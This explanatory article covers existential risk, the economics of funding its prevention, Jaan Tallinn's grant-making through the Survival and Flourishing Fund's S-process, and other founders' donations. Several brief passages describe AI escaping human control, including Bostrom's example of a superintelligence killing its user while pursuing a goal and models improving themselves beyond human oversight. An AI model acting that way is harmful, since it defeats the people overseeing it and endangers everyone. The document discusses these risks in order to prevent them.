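# Technology founders, existential risk and engineering practice

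## What is an existential risk, and how can a founder affect one?

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build the internet-calling service Skype, is one of a small group of technology founders who fund work on existential risks, which are threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. He also holds a large stake in Anthropic, a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable AI models of its time). In December 2026 he told the BBC that the training of new models should stop, but that people could keep using existing ones (Dina, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, 2026).

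### Risks with and without a way back

The standard definition of an existential risk goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (2002) defines it as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The paper sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover, and existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. By comparison, a car theft affects one person, who recovers, and a recession hurts a country, which also recovers. A genocide can end a people, but it is not global.

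The second half of that definition matters because extinction alone is a poor test. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, so Bostrom's 2013 restatement refers to "premature" extinction. People could also survive but lose nearly everything their descendants might have had. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential risks more briefly as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and distinguishes three ways this could happen: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia.

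A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm from which humanity could recover. Examples include the influenza of 1918, which killed tens of millions of people, and a world war with conventional weapons. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2022 paper, uses the term more broadly and treats existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic ones. The narrower usage separates the two by whether humanity could recover, so the same weapon can pose either kind of risk. Bostrom considered a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan recoverable, but counted an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union as a possible existential disaster.

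Two features of Bostrom's definition are easy to miss. One is that a risk depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic explosion there was some concern that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk of its day, since nobody could then rule it out. The other is that "potential" carries a view of what the future is for. Bostrom counts a permanent halt to technological development as an existential disaster in its own right, even if people live on. Beard and Torres (2024), who trace the history of the field, connect its earliest strand with transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to move beyond the limits of human biology. A reader who rejects that belief can still accept that extinction and irreversible collapse belong on the list. (A temporary pause in AI training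 is no existential disaster on anyone's definition. A permanent one might be, on Bostrom's.)

Three examples give an idea of the range.

An asteroid strike is an example of a natural existential risk. Impacts large enough to wipe out humanity are extremely rare, and astronomers can look for the asteroids years ahead. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, said that better detection has lowered this risk in recent decades.

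Very lethal germs in nature often spread poorly because their hosts die or take to their beds too soon, but someone engineering a pandemic does not have to accept that trade-off. People can also create a dangerous germ without bad intentions. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and instead produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

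The third example is AI that escapes human control. A system could cause a catastrophe without malice if it pursued a goal slightly different from what people want and was too competent for them to correct in time. In Bostrom's version, someone asks a superintelligent system to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

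Ord puts the total chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, with AI at roughly 10 per cent and engineered pandemics at roughly 3 per cent. These are one informed person's judgements, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his caveat that readers should take only the order of magnitude from them. For AI, Leigh's lecture cites a broader source, a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. The survey shows that the worry is common among specialists, but not that they can forecast such an outcome.

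### Why prevention goes short of money

Protection against extinction is what economists call a public good. Whoever pays for it protects everyone, and cannot shut out those who paid nothing.

Suppose a programme costs $20 billion and cuts the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000. A country of 50 million people can expect it to save 500 of its citizens. If the government values a life saved at $10 million, the benefit to the country is $5 billion, well below the programme's cost. For all eight billion people on Earth, the expected benefit is 80,000 lives, or $800 billion. The programme is therefore worth funding for the world as a whole but not for any single country of that size, and each government can hope that another will pay. In the notation of Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture, where M stands for effort at prevention, MSB(M) > MPB(M), meaning that the benefit to society of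 a little more effort exceeds the benefit to whoever makes it. This gap is even wider for a private company than for a country.

People who are not yet born make it wider again. They have the most to lose, and they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. Leigh writes the value at stake as

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

where c_t is what people consume at time t, u is the wellbeing they get from it, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and E marks an average over possible futures. S_t equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. In a recession c falls and then comes back. After extinction S stays at zero, and every later term in the sum disappears.

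People disagree about how much those later terms are worth. On the total view, extra happy lives make the world better, so extinction destroys an enormous amount of value. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and it can't be worse for people who never exist. The discount rate matters as much as the ethics. At 5 per cent a year, one life now outweighs eight billion lives five centuries from now, a conclusion Leigh expects most people to reject.

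If humanity faces a constant chance h of extinction each year, it survives to time t with probability e^(−ht), and the formula gives the future the weight e^(−(ρ+h)t). The risk of extinction therefore discounts the future in the same way as impatience. *The Paradox of Doom*, a 2025 economics paper, builds on this mechanism to argue that a greater danger of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it. Ord's figure of one in six per century is about 0.18 per cent a year, which adds little to the 3 to 5 per cent discount rate that economists commonly use. For someone who fears extinction within a few years, as Tallinn does, h would be much larger than ρ.

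The case for preventing existential catastrophes should not rest entirely on future people. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the cost-benefit analysis governments already apply to other policies supports much more spending on prevention for the sake of people alive today. They think an appeal to future generations would also justify extreme sacrifices now, which a democratic government cannot ask for. Leigh reports a similar result from the economist Charles Jones, who calculates that in some versions of a model it is worth spending 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI's existential risk even if future generations count for nothing. In Jones's baseline version the figure is above 8 per cent. Such results depend heavily on the assumed probability of disaster.

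That probability is hard to estimate. About one house in 300 catches fire each year, so insurers can price the risk and cities know how many firefighters to hire. Nobody has a record like that for human extinction. Bostrom points out that trial and error cannot work when there is no chance to learn from the first error. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, considers this inability to learn from experience a better argument for precaution than uncertainty itself. Wiener adds that people neglect dangers when they cannot recall an example, and go numb when the number of victims is very large. Leigh infers that official estimates of the risk may be too low. That is possible, but the lack of a record is not evidence that they are too low rather than too high, and the people who raise the alarm have no better way to check their own estimates.

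Politics adds a further difficulty, because ministers can get television coverage for responding well to a flood but have nothing to show for preventing a catastrophe. Ord often compares the budget of the international body that upholds the ban on biological weapons, which was $1.4 million a year in about 2020, with that of an average McDonald's restaurant, which was larger. Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* repeats the comparison.

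Private money can fill part of this gap. A donor who cares about strangers can weigh the benefits to the whole world rather than to one country, needs nobody's vote, and can pay before a disaster has shown the need. But private donations are small relative to what is needed. One per cent of GDP in the United States alone is around $300 billion a year, which no founder could keep up for long. A donor can realistically pay for cheap, early work such as research, new institutes and attempts to persuade governments. In 2002 Bostrom preferred an international framework that shares the cost fairly, and on that view private giving is a stopgap. The public-good argument also doesn't establish whether a rich individual will choose well.

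### Five channels

A founder can act on an existential risk in five ways.

- Grants: the founder gives money to researchers, charities or campaigners and expects no return. Tallinn has funded AI safety projects for years, according to Forbes.kz's *How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire* (2026, in Russian).
- Investments: the founder buys a share of a company and may gain some say in how it behaves, as well as a profit. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic.
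- Founding organisations: the founder helps to start an institute that can outlive any single grant. Tallinn co-founded Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as The Brussels Times notes in *Skype co-founder fears human extinction due to AI* (2026).
- Public speech: the founder uses fame to get a hearing. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both backed a call for slower AI development by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to IBTimes UK's *Altman Matches Anthropic's AI Auditor Pledge While Musk Offers Three-Word Slowdown Backing* (2026).
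- Political spending: the founder pays for candidates, campaign groups or lobbyists in order to change the law.

These channels may not all change the risk in the same direction. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture treats the probability of extinction as a function π(A, D), which rises with dangerous capability A and falls with defensive capacity D. Markets reward companies for raising A, because a more capable model earns money. They pay much less for D, because the benefits of safety spill over to rivals and later generations. A grant for safety research is meant to raise D. An investment in a frontier AI company can raise both, since the company may spend the money on safety research or on a stronger model, and the effect on π depends on the balance between the two.

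### Effective altruism, AI safety and engineering practice

The effective altruism movement tries to find and fund whatever does the most good per dollar or hour. Ord, who helped to start it, first worked on global poverty and pledged to give away at least a tenth of lifetime income. Ord turned to existential risk later, with some reluctance, after concluding that it was as urgent as present suffering and even more neglected. The movement is closely associated with longtermism, an ethical view that gives great weight to the long-run future, and Beard and Torres trace a second strand of existential risk research to this view. Its adherents disagree about how far to take it. Bostrom proposed as a rule of thumb that people acting for humanity as a whole should maximise the chance of avoiding existential disaster. MacAskill and Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), reject this as a sole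 priority because many actions could shape the long-term future in other ways.

AI safety is work meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. Alignment researchers try to make a system pursue what people actually want. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside a model. Others test models for dangerous abilities before release, attack them on purpose to find weaknesses, or monitor them in use. Leigh doubts that any of these would be enough alone.

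Much of this is still research rather than engineering practice. A method counts as engineering practice when the people who design and operate a technology use it routinely and others can hold them to it through a contract, a technical standard, an inspector or a court. A test that exists only in a published paper does not qualify, but it would if every company had to run it before releasing a model and somebody could stop the release when the model failed.

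In 2002, Bostrom discussed tiny machines that copy themselves and might, by accident, consume the living world. He thought "responsible engineering practices" could make such an accident extremely unlikely. Designers could avoid self-copying, make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild, keep them in sealed spaces, or build them so that almost any random change would stop them working. Bostrom was much less confident that people would keep to such rules under pressure. Countries could technically have used nuclear technology only for power stations, but several built weapons with it.

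## How does Jaan Tallinn decide what to fund?

Jaan Tallinn leaves most of the detailed decisions to other people. In his published grant rounds, he appoints a panel of advisers, states how much he values each one's judgement, and has software turn their estimates into a list of grants. He can still change the list.

### From Skype to two institutes

Tallinn helped program Kazaa, a file-sharing program, and was then a founding engineer of Skype, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography *Jaan Tallinn*. eBay bought Skype in 2005. In 2009 he became interested in existential risk through the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who argued that people would probably lose control of a machine much smarter than they were. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, judged that Tallinn had arguably done more than any other technology investor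 to address that danger.

The argument that persuaded Tallinn was recursive self-improvement, which he called "the main realization" in a 2018 conversation, *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat*. If an AI system becomes good enough at AI research to design a better system, the new system will also be a better researcher and can design a better one again, and the cycle may soon run faster than people can follow. Whether the cycle speeds up this much depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find, which can't be determined from the argument alone. Tallinn still relies on the argument. When he called for a halt to training in December 2026, he warned that models could begin to improve themselves without human intervention, according to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026).

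In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and gave about $200,000 to start it. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. TIME magazine cited his founding and funding of both when it put him on its 2026 list of influential philanthropists, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*.

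At the start, Tallinn's name may have mattered as much as his money. In the fireside chat, he recalled that the people with the arguments needed a "brand" before others would take them seriously. Price had heard those arguments many times but, by Tallinn's account, began to take them seriously only when someone with "a reputation of being practical in software" did. A reputation in software is weak evidence that an argument about extinction is correct, but it evidently led Price to consider the argument seriously.

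### Why he backs rival approaches

In 2020 Tallinn named AI, synthetic biology and "unknown unknowns" as the threats that worried him most. He did not expect climate change to be an existential risk unless there was runaway warming. His grants follow roughly the same order. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis of his largest grant round of 2025, reports that 86 per cent of the money went to AI and 7 per cent to protection against biological threats. The rest went to other causes, including longevity, forecasting and mathematics.

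Tallinn is much less sure what to do about AI than he is that it should be the top priority. When a reader asked whether he had a plan for giving his money away before advanced AI arrived, he answered that he had "no plan" and that his timelines were "quite uncertain". He added that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, "it’s not obvious at all what to spend it on".

It makes sense for a donor in that position to fund several approaches at once. The first few hundred thousand dollars usually help a small group more than the next few hundred thousand, so giving everything to one favourite gains little unless the donor has good reason to think it is the best. The 2025 recipients included METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities; SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA; the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who cover AI; and the Machine Intelligence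 Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

Tallinn is Estonian but gives mostly to American groups, which he attributes partly to "path-dependency". When he became interested in AI safety, nearly everyone who knew anything about it lived around San Francisco, with a few more in Oxford, and he found his collaborators there.

### How much he has given

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn made a public commitment for 2020 to 2024 that was tied to the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. For 2024, he owed 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year, $2,100, for a total of $42 million. Tallinn (2025), in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, reported grants of $51 million, plus $2.0 million for administration and grant-making software. The formula suits a donor with wealth in cryptocurrency because he owes more when the price stays high all year, but not when it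 spikes briefly.

Tallinn kept giving after his pledge ended at the end of 2024. He made over $4 million in grants in the first quarter of 2025 and promised at least $10 million to that year's round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the main public channel for his money. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, had earlier made grants from his donations. His investments, including his stake in Anthropic, are separate from his grants. Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei approached him in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz.

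The table below shows totals for the rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2025 figure comes from the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

| Year | Rounds, in $ million | Total, in $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.01 | 2.0 |
| 2020 | 1.82 + 3.63 | 5.4 |
| 2021 | 9.76 + 9.61 | 19.4 |
| 2022 | 8.06 + 10.0 | 18.1 |
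| 2023 | 21.0 + 21.29 | 42.3 |
| 2024 | 19.86 + 4.1 | 24.0 |
| 2025 | 34.92 | 34.9 |

That makes about $146 million in seven years. The total includes money from other funders who joined some of the rounds, and it leaves out some of Tallinn's giving, since his own total for 2024 is about twice the fund's. The 2023 figure includes $9.62 million that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, had organised and that Tallinn asked the fund to count. The smaller round of 2024 paid for work on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", devices that would let outsiders check or limit how someone uses an AI chip.

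Several of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds ended well above its forecasts. It distributed $21 million in the first round of 2023, against an estimate of $10 million, and recommended $34.33 million in the 2025 round, against an estimate of $10 million to $20 million. For 2026, it planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million and expected to announce the main results in September and the rest by the end of November.

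### The S-process, step by step

The fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". A recommender is an adviser who states how much each extra dollar to each applicant is worth. The procedure has changed a little from year to year, but it runs roughly like this:

1. An organisation applies, and the form also serves as a request for a speculation grant, a quick grant that comes before the main decision. About 40 people whom the fund calls speculators make these grants from a combined budget of around $20 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An applicant needs one to be sure of a place in the round, although a recommender can occasionally bring in another.
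2. Tallinn chooses the recommenders. In 2021 he looked for a variety of views and a mix of new and returning people, and left part of the selection to chance.
3. Each recommender draws a value curve for each application, using three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which another dollar would be worth nothing, and how the line bends in between.
4. The recommenders read one another's notes, argue over the disagreements that could change the result, and revise their curves. A recommender with a conflict of interest may answer questions about the applicant but cannot fund it.
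5. Tallinn draws the same kind of curve for each recommender. This records how much he values the first dollar that passes through that person's hands, and how quickly the value falls.
6. The software hands out the money in small steps of $1,000. Each step goes to the recommender whom Tallinn's curves rank highest at that moment, and then to the application which that recommender's curves rank highest. Both curves fall a little, and the software repeats the step until the money runs out.
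7. Tallinn makes his final adjustments.

With a straight line, the value of the next dollar is

v(x) = v₀ · (1 − x/m)

where x is the money the applicant has already received in the round, v₀ is the value of the first dollar and m is the amount at which the value reaches zero. The area under the line up to x gives the worth of the whole grant.

Recommenders can also decline to spend. In 2021 the list of applicants included an imaginary one called "hold", and money given to it went back to the funders for a later round.

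Tallinn has the final say over his grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, funders keep the right to make grants that the process did not endorse. In 2025 the fund also warned that Tallinn might not complete some recommended grants if the logistics were too difficult.

Since 2025 the main round has had three tracks. The Main Track has six recommenders and covers everything that is relevant to humanity's survival and flourishing. The Freedom Track has three recommenders, who look for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority in governments or companies. The Fairness Track also has three, who look for uses of AI that empower the disempowered. Applicants can flag their work for the Freedom or Fairness Track, but every recommender in the main round may fund any eligible applicant.

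In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders and a budget of $2 million to $4 million. The new rounds are meant for groups that earlier rounds may have passed over. Climate change is an odd fit with Tallinn's ranking of risks, but the fund justifies including it partly because AI uses energy and partly because carbon emissions are already visible and easy to measure.

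### A small example

In an invented example of the allocation rule, a funder trusts two recommenders, A and B, equally and has $400,000 to give in steps of $100,000. The figures below are values per dollar, and each falls in a straight line.

- A values project X at 10, falling to zero at $200,000, and project Y at 4, falling to zero at $400,000.
- B values project Z at 9, falling to zero at $300,000, and project Y at 4, falling to zero at $400,000.

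A sees no value in Z, and B sees none in X. Because the funder trusts them equally, they take turns.

| Step | Recommender | Best option | Next best | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | X at 10 | Y at 4 | X |
| 2 | B | Z at 9 | Y at 4 | Z |
| 3 | A | X at 5 | Y at 4 | X |
| 4 | B | Z at 6 | Y at 4 | Z |

X and Z get $200,000 each. Y gets nothing, although it is the only project that both recommenders like.

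Now suppose the funder averages the two sets of values first. X starts at 5, Z at 4.5 and Y at 4, so each gets one of the first three steps. Y and Z then tie at 3 for the last step. Y gets $100,000 or $200,000 in total, depending on how the funder breaks the tie.

A and B would both prefer the averaged result, even judged by their own curves. Under the turn-taking rule, the grants are worth 10 to A (the area under the curve for X, in units of $100,000) and 12 to B. Under averaging, they are worth at least 11 to A and at least 13.5 to B. Y is a public good for the two of them. When A pays for Y, B benefits too, but only A's preferences count on A's turn. The same problem, on a far larger scale, keeps governments from paying for protection against extinction.

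The large steps exaggerate the effect. With steps of $1,000, A would switch some money to Y as soon as the value of X fell to 4, and B would do the same a little later. Y would then get about $74,000, compared with about $158,000 under averaging. Both recommenders would still be better off with the average, but by less.

### What the rule gains and loses

The fund deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over projects that every recommender is excited to fund. A committee that needs agreement tends to pick proposals nobody minds, so a strange idea that would have turned out well may never get its first grant. This is a serious drawback in a field where nobody knows what works.

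The turn-taking rule also keeps recommenders from gaining an advantage over each other by exaggerating. If B tripled every number in the example, the four steps would not change, because only the order of B's own preferences matters on B's turn. Under plain averaging, B's inflated numbers would give Z and Y $200,000 each and leave X with nothing.

One drawback is that nobody has a veto. Suppose twelve careful people estimate the value of a useless project, and each estimate is somewhat too high or too low. The person with the highest estimate, who is the most likely to have overestimated, may fund it. Funding a useless project only wastes money. A harmful project, such as research that speeds up a dangerous technology, is a more serious problem, because the other eleven can lower the enthusiast's curve only by persuading that person. The main safeguards are the discussions and Tallinn's final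 judgement.

In 2025 the fund partly corrected the bias against shared favourites by adding a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", an imaginary recommender whose curves are the average of the real recommenders' curves, weighted so that each has equal influence. The fund used these averaged curves to allocate $3.58 million, about a tenth of the round.

The list of grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund announcement contains recognisable versions of both kinds of project. FAR AI, a research group, got $919,000, of which the averaging adviser supplied $676,000 and the three tracks together only $243,000. That looks like Y. MIRI got $1,607,000, of which $1,561,000 came from the three people on the Freedom Track and nothing from the averaging adviser. (Two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, so the rule on conflicts of interest may explain part of this.)

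The funder's trust in each recommender can matter more than any of these details. The fund had expected the Freedom Track to direct $2 million to $4 million, but it directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the $14.97 million from the six people on the Main Track. The Fairness Track, which started with the same budget, directed $1.8 million. The published totals do not show how much of this difference came from Tallinn's curves and how much from his final adjustments, but either way he had a large say over whose judgement counted among the twelve recommenders.

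### What applicants learn to do

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer, was a recommender in the second round of 2021 and again in 2025. In his account of the 2021 round, he praised his colleagues for being honest and cooperative but was much more critical of what applicants learned from the process. His first advice to anyone who wanted money was to apply and to ask for a lot.

The second piece of advice follows from the shape of the curves. Suppose the money runs out when the next dollar is worth 5, and a recommender values a charity's first dollar at 10. If the charity can use at most $200,000, a straight line from 10 to 0 reaches 5 at $100,000, and the grant stops there. If the charity persuades the recommender that it could find some use for $400,000, the grant doubles to $200,000, even though the charity's best work hasn't changed. Mowshowitz thought that recommenders tried to correct for this but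 fell far short.

He saw a similar pressure to grow after the grant. A group that raises money and spends it finds it easier to raise more, so it has little reason to stay small or to close once its job is done. In his round, the recommenders told a few recipients not to feel obliged to spend the money soon, though he was unsure how much that would help.

The recommenders' habits created incentives beyond those in the formula. Busy recommenders liked projects that fitted a familiar story, such as a plan to write papers on AI policy. They also relied on what they had heard about an applicant's competence, and even a vague doubt could greatly reduce the applicant's chances. These habits favour insiders. Most of the money in that round went to groups with explicit links to effective altruism, although the fund has no formal tie to the movement and Mowshowitz does not belong to it.

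The rule was designed to reward one person's excitement, but in his experience it did not require much excitement. There was more money than good projects with a clear case, so an applicant mostly had to convince one person that a grant was better than no grant. Any single recommender in control of the whole $9.6 million would have returned a substantial part of it.

That last observation probably no longer holds. By 2025 Tallinn wanted applicants to raise money more widely because the fund's money was "getting ridiculously contested". When money is short, funding stops at a higher value, so lukewarm support from one recommender is no longer enough. A large request still has an advantage, though, because that advantage comes from the slope of the line.

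Speculation grants let small groups get some money within about a month instead of waiting six to eight months for a full round. They also move part of the selection earlier, since most applicants whom the speculators turned down in past rounds never reached the recommenders. For this reason, although more than 95 per cent of the applications that recommenders evaluated in those rounds had a speculation grant, that figure is not an acceptance rate. Recipients can keep a speculation grant even if the recommenders later recommend a smaller amount. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety received a speculation grant of $433,911 and a later recommendation of $289,000.

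The fund also responds to scarce money with matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only as other donors give. Applicants who accepted one in 2025 got a boost in the allocation, because the software counted the outside money they would have to raise. These pledges made up $9.71 million of the $34.33 million the fund recommended. MIRI's matching pledge was $1,392,000, so most of its grant depended on finding other donors who agreed with the Freedom Track.

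## Which other founders have paid, and how much?

A matching pledge pays out only if somebody else gives. Tallinn was not the first rich founder to fund work on very large risks, and he is far from the biggest donor now. Comparing him with the others is hard because many of their gifts came as shares or cryptocurrency, and the published figures mix money spent with money promised.

### Before AI was the main concern

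Ted Turner, who founded the television channel CNN, set up the Nuclear Threat Initiative in 2001 with Sam Nunn, a former American senator. The organization works to keep nuclear weapons and materials from being used or stolen, and later took on biological threats. Turner promised $250 million over five years, mostly in shares of the media company AOL Time Warner. The shares then lost most of their value, so the promise was soon worth much less.

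In 2005, James Martin, a computer consultant and author, gave Oxford University about $100 million to open a school to study the coming century's problems. The school housed the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed until the university closed it in 2024. Jeff Skoll, eBay's first president, put $100 million into the Skoll Global Threats Fund in 2009. The fund covered climate change, pandemics, water shortages, nuclear weapons and conflict in the Middle East, but not AI. Most of these subjects are better described as global catastrophic risks than as existential ones.

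Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was an unusually early donor. He began giving money to the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, in 2006, and his foundation gave it roughly $1.6 million over about a decade. That is very small compared with the other sums here, but the institute had few large donors at the time.

### Elon Musk's $10 million

In January 2015 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute, one of the two that Tallinn co-founded, invited proposals from researchers, and that July it announced a first round of about $7 million for 37 projects. The grants averaged about $190,000, which might support a small university team for a year or two.

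Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that spends most of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's donations, added about $1.2 million to Musk's gift for the round. Counting both gifts and the institute's grants would count most of the dollars twice, and the same problem affects every attempt to total the field's funding.

Musk also co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 and gave it more than the $10 million he gave the institute. OpenAI used its donations to build AI systems as well as to study their safety, so the gift to the institute was more clearly for AI safety.

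### Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, and his wife, Tuna, left her job as a journalist to run their giving. They give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures, while the staff of Open Philanthropy find and recommend the grants. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and now also seeks money from other donors.

Coefficient has given away $7 billion, most of it from the couple's fortune, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Most of the money has nothing to do with existential risk. Coefficient is a large funder of global health and of work against cruelty to farm animals. It has promised $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028 to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective health programmes (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments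 to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). At least $2 billion of that is for malaria.

The figures for existential risk are smaller but growing very quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives yearly sums for AI safety (technical research, security, and bringing new people into the field) and for biosecurity. The table shows these sums alongside the grant rounds of Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, all in millions of dollars.

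| Year | Coefficient, AI safety | Coefficient, biosecurity | Survival and Flourishing Fund, all causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 168 | 30 | 24 |
| 2025 | 351 | 65 | 35 |
| 2026 | over 1,000 expected | over 150 so far | 20 to 40 planned |

In 2024 Coefficient committed about seven times as much to AI safety as Tallinn's fund distributed to all causes, and by 2026 the ratio was at least 25 to one. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. The gap between the donors themselves was smaller in 2024, since Tallinn also gave outside the fund.

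A few large grants account for part of the rise. Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The grant is Coefficient's largest for AI safety so far and exceeds the total that Tallinn's fund distributed from 2019 to 2025. Redwood Research, which studies how to stay safe when a model may be working against its operators, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, will get $68 million over three years.

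The two organisations also decide differently. The S-process uses a panel and software, while Coefficient has a staff member investigate the grant, and typically only one more person has to approve it. This can be very fast. Coefficient first spoke with Jacob Tsimerman, the founder of an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, and approved an initial $10 million for the institute 12 days later. Under both systems, a project can get money without convincing a large committee. But Coefficient's investigators are employees who follow one field for years, while a recommender in the S-process serves for a round.

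Coefficient gives two reasons for the hurry. Its head of AI safety and biosecurity grants thinks AI that transforms the world may be only a few years away. The organisation also expects a wave of new donations, and an institute needs time to hire and plan before it can use a large sum well. Money now should therefore be worth more than the same money in two years. Coefficient seems more confident than Tallinn that it can find things to fund, and says its main limit is staff time.

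Coefficient's 2026 figures of over $1 billion for AI safety, $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations and $150 million for biosecurity add up to more than $2.15 billion, before anything for farm animals. Yet Smith reported in September that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion that year. Some of the gap may be due to the dates of the estimates, and the rest probably comes from the difference between commitments and payments. A three-year grant can be counted in full in the year Coefficient approves it, although the recipient spends it over all three, so some of the AI safety money committed in 2026 may fund work in later years.

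### Two cryptocurrency fortunes

Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, the network behind ether, the currency to which Tallinn tied his pledge. His largest gift to the field was in Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose makers had sent him a huge quantity unasked. In 2021 he gave part of this to the Future of Life Institute, which reported assets of $665.8 million that year. In dollars, the gift was more than 60 times Musk's gift to the same institute. Buterin also gave MIRI about $4.4 million in ether.

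The $665.8 million is what the institute owned. The institute could spend it over many years, so the figure can't be compared directly with a year of grants from Coefficient or Tallinn.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was close to the effective altruism movement, gave money more quickly but for a shorter time. In February 2022 the FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. It funded work on AI, pandemics and other matters that could affect the long-term future, and by September it had committed about $160 million.

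In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange could not pay them. Billions of dollars of their money had gone to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

When FTX collapsed, some recipients had already hired people or signed leases, relying on grants that would now not be paid. Others had received their money but might lose it, because the managers of the bankruptcy could try to recover payments for FTX's creditors. Effective Ventures, which ran several of the best-known effective altruism organisations, agreed to hand over about $27 million, equal to what it had received from FTX in 2022. The $160 million is therefore an upper limit on what the Future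 Fund's grants were worth to the field, and the real figure is lower by whatever was never paid or was returned.

### The Anthropic founders' pledge

The seven co-founders of Anthropic have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company. If they keep the promise and much of the money goes to AI safety, they will have given the field far more than any earlier donor.

The size of the pledge is easy to check. Each co-founder holds about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, at $83 each, so the calculation is

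7 × 240 million × $83 × 0.8 ≈ $112 billion

This matches the figure in the press. A month earlier, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, had valued the same pledge at less than $80 billion, using the last price private investors had paid. The pledge's value rose by more than $30 billion, although nobody pledged more shares.

The Anthropic co-founders' pledge does not bind them. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's filing before the sale describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The co-founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. They also can't sell most of their shares yet. The restriction lasts up to a year after the sale but may end earlier, and part of each holding could become sellable after about 180 days. Unlike Tallinn's earlier pledge,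 theirs has no yearly minimum that outsiders could check, and no deadline.

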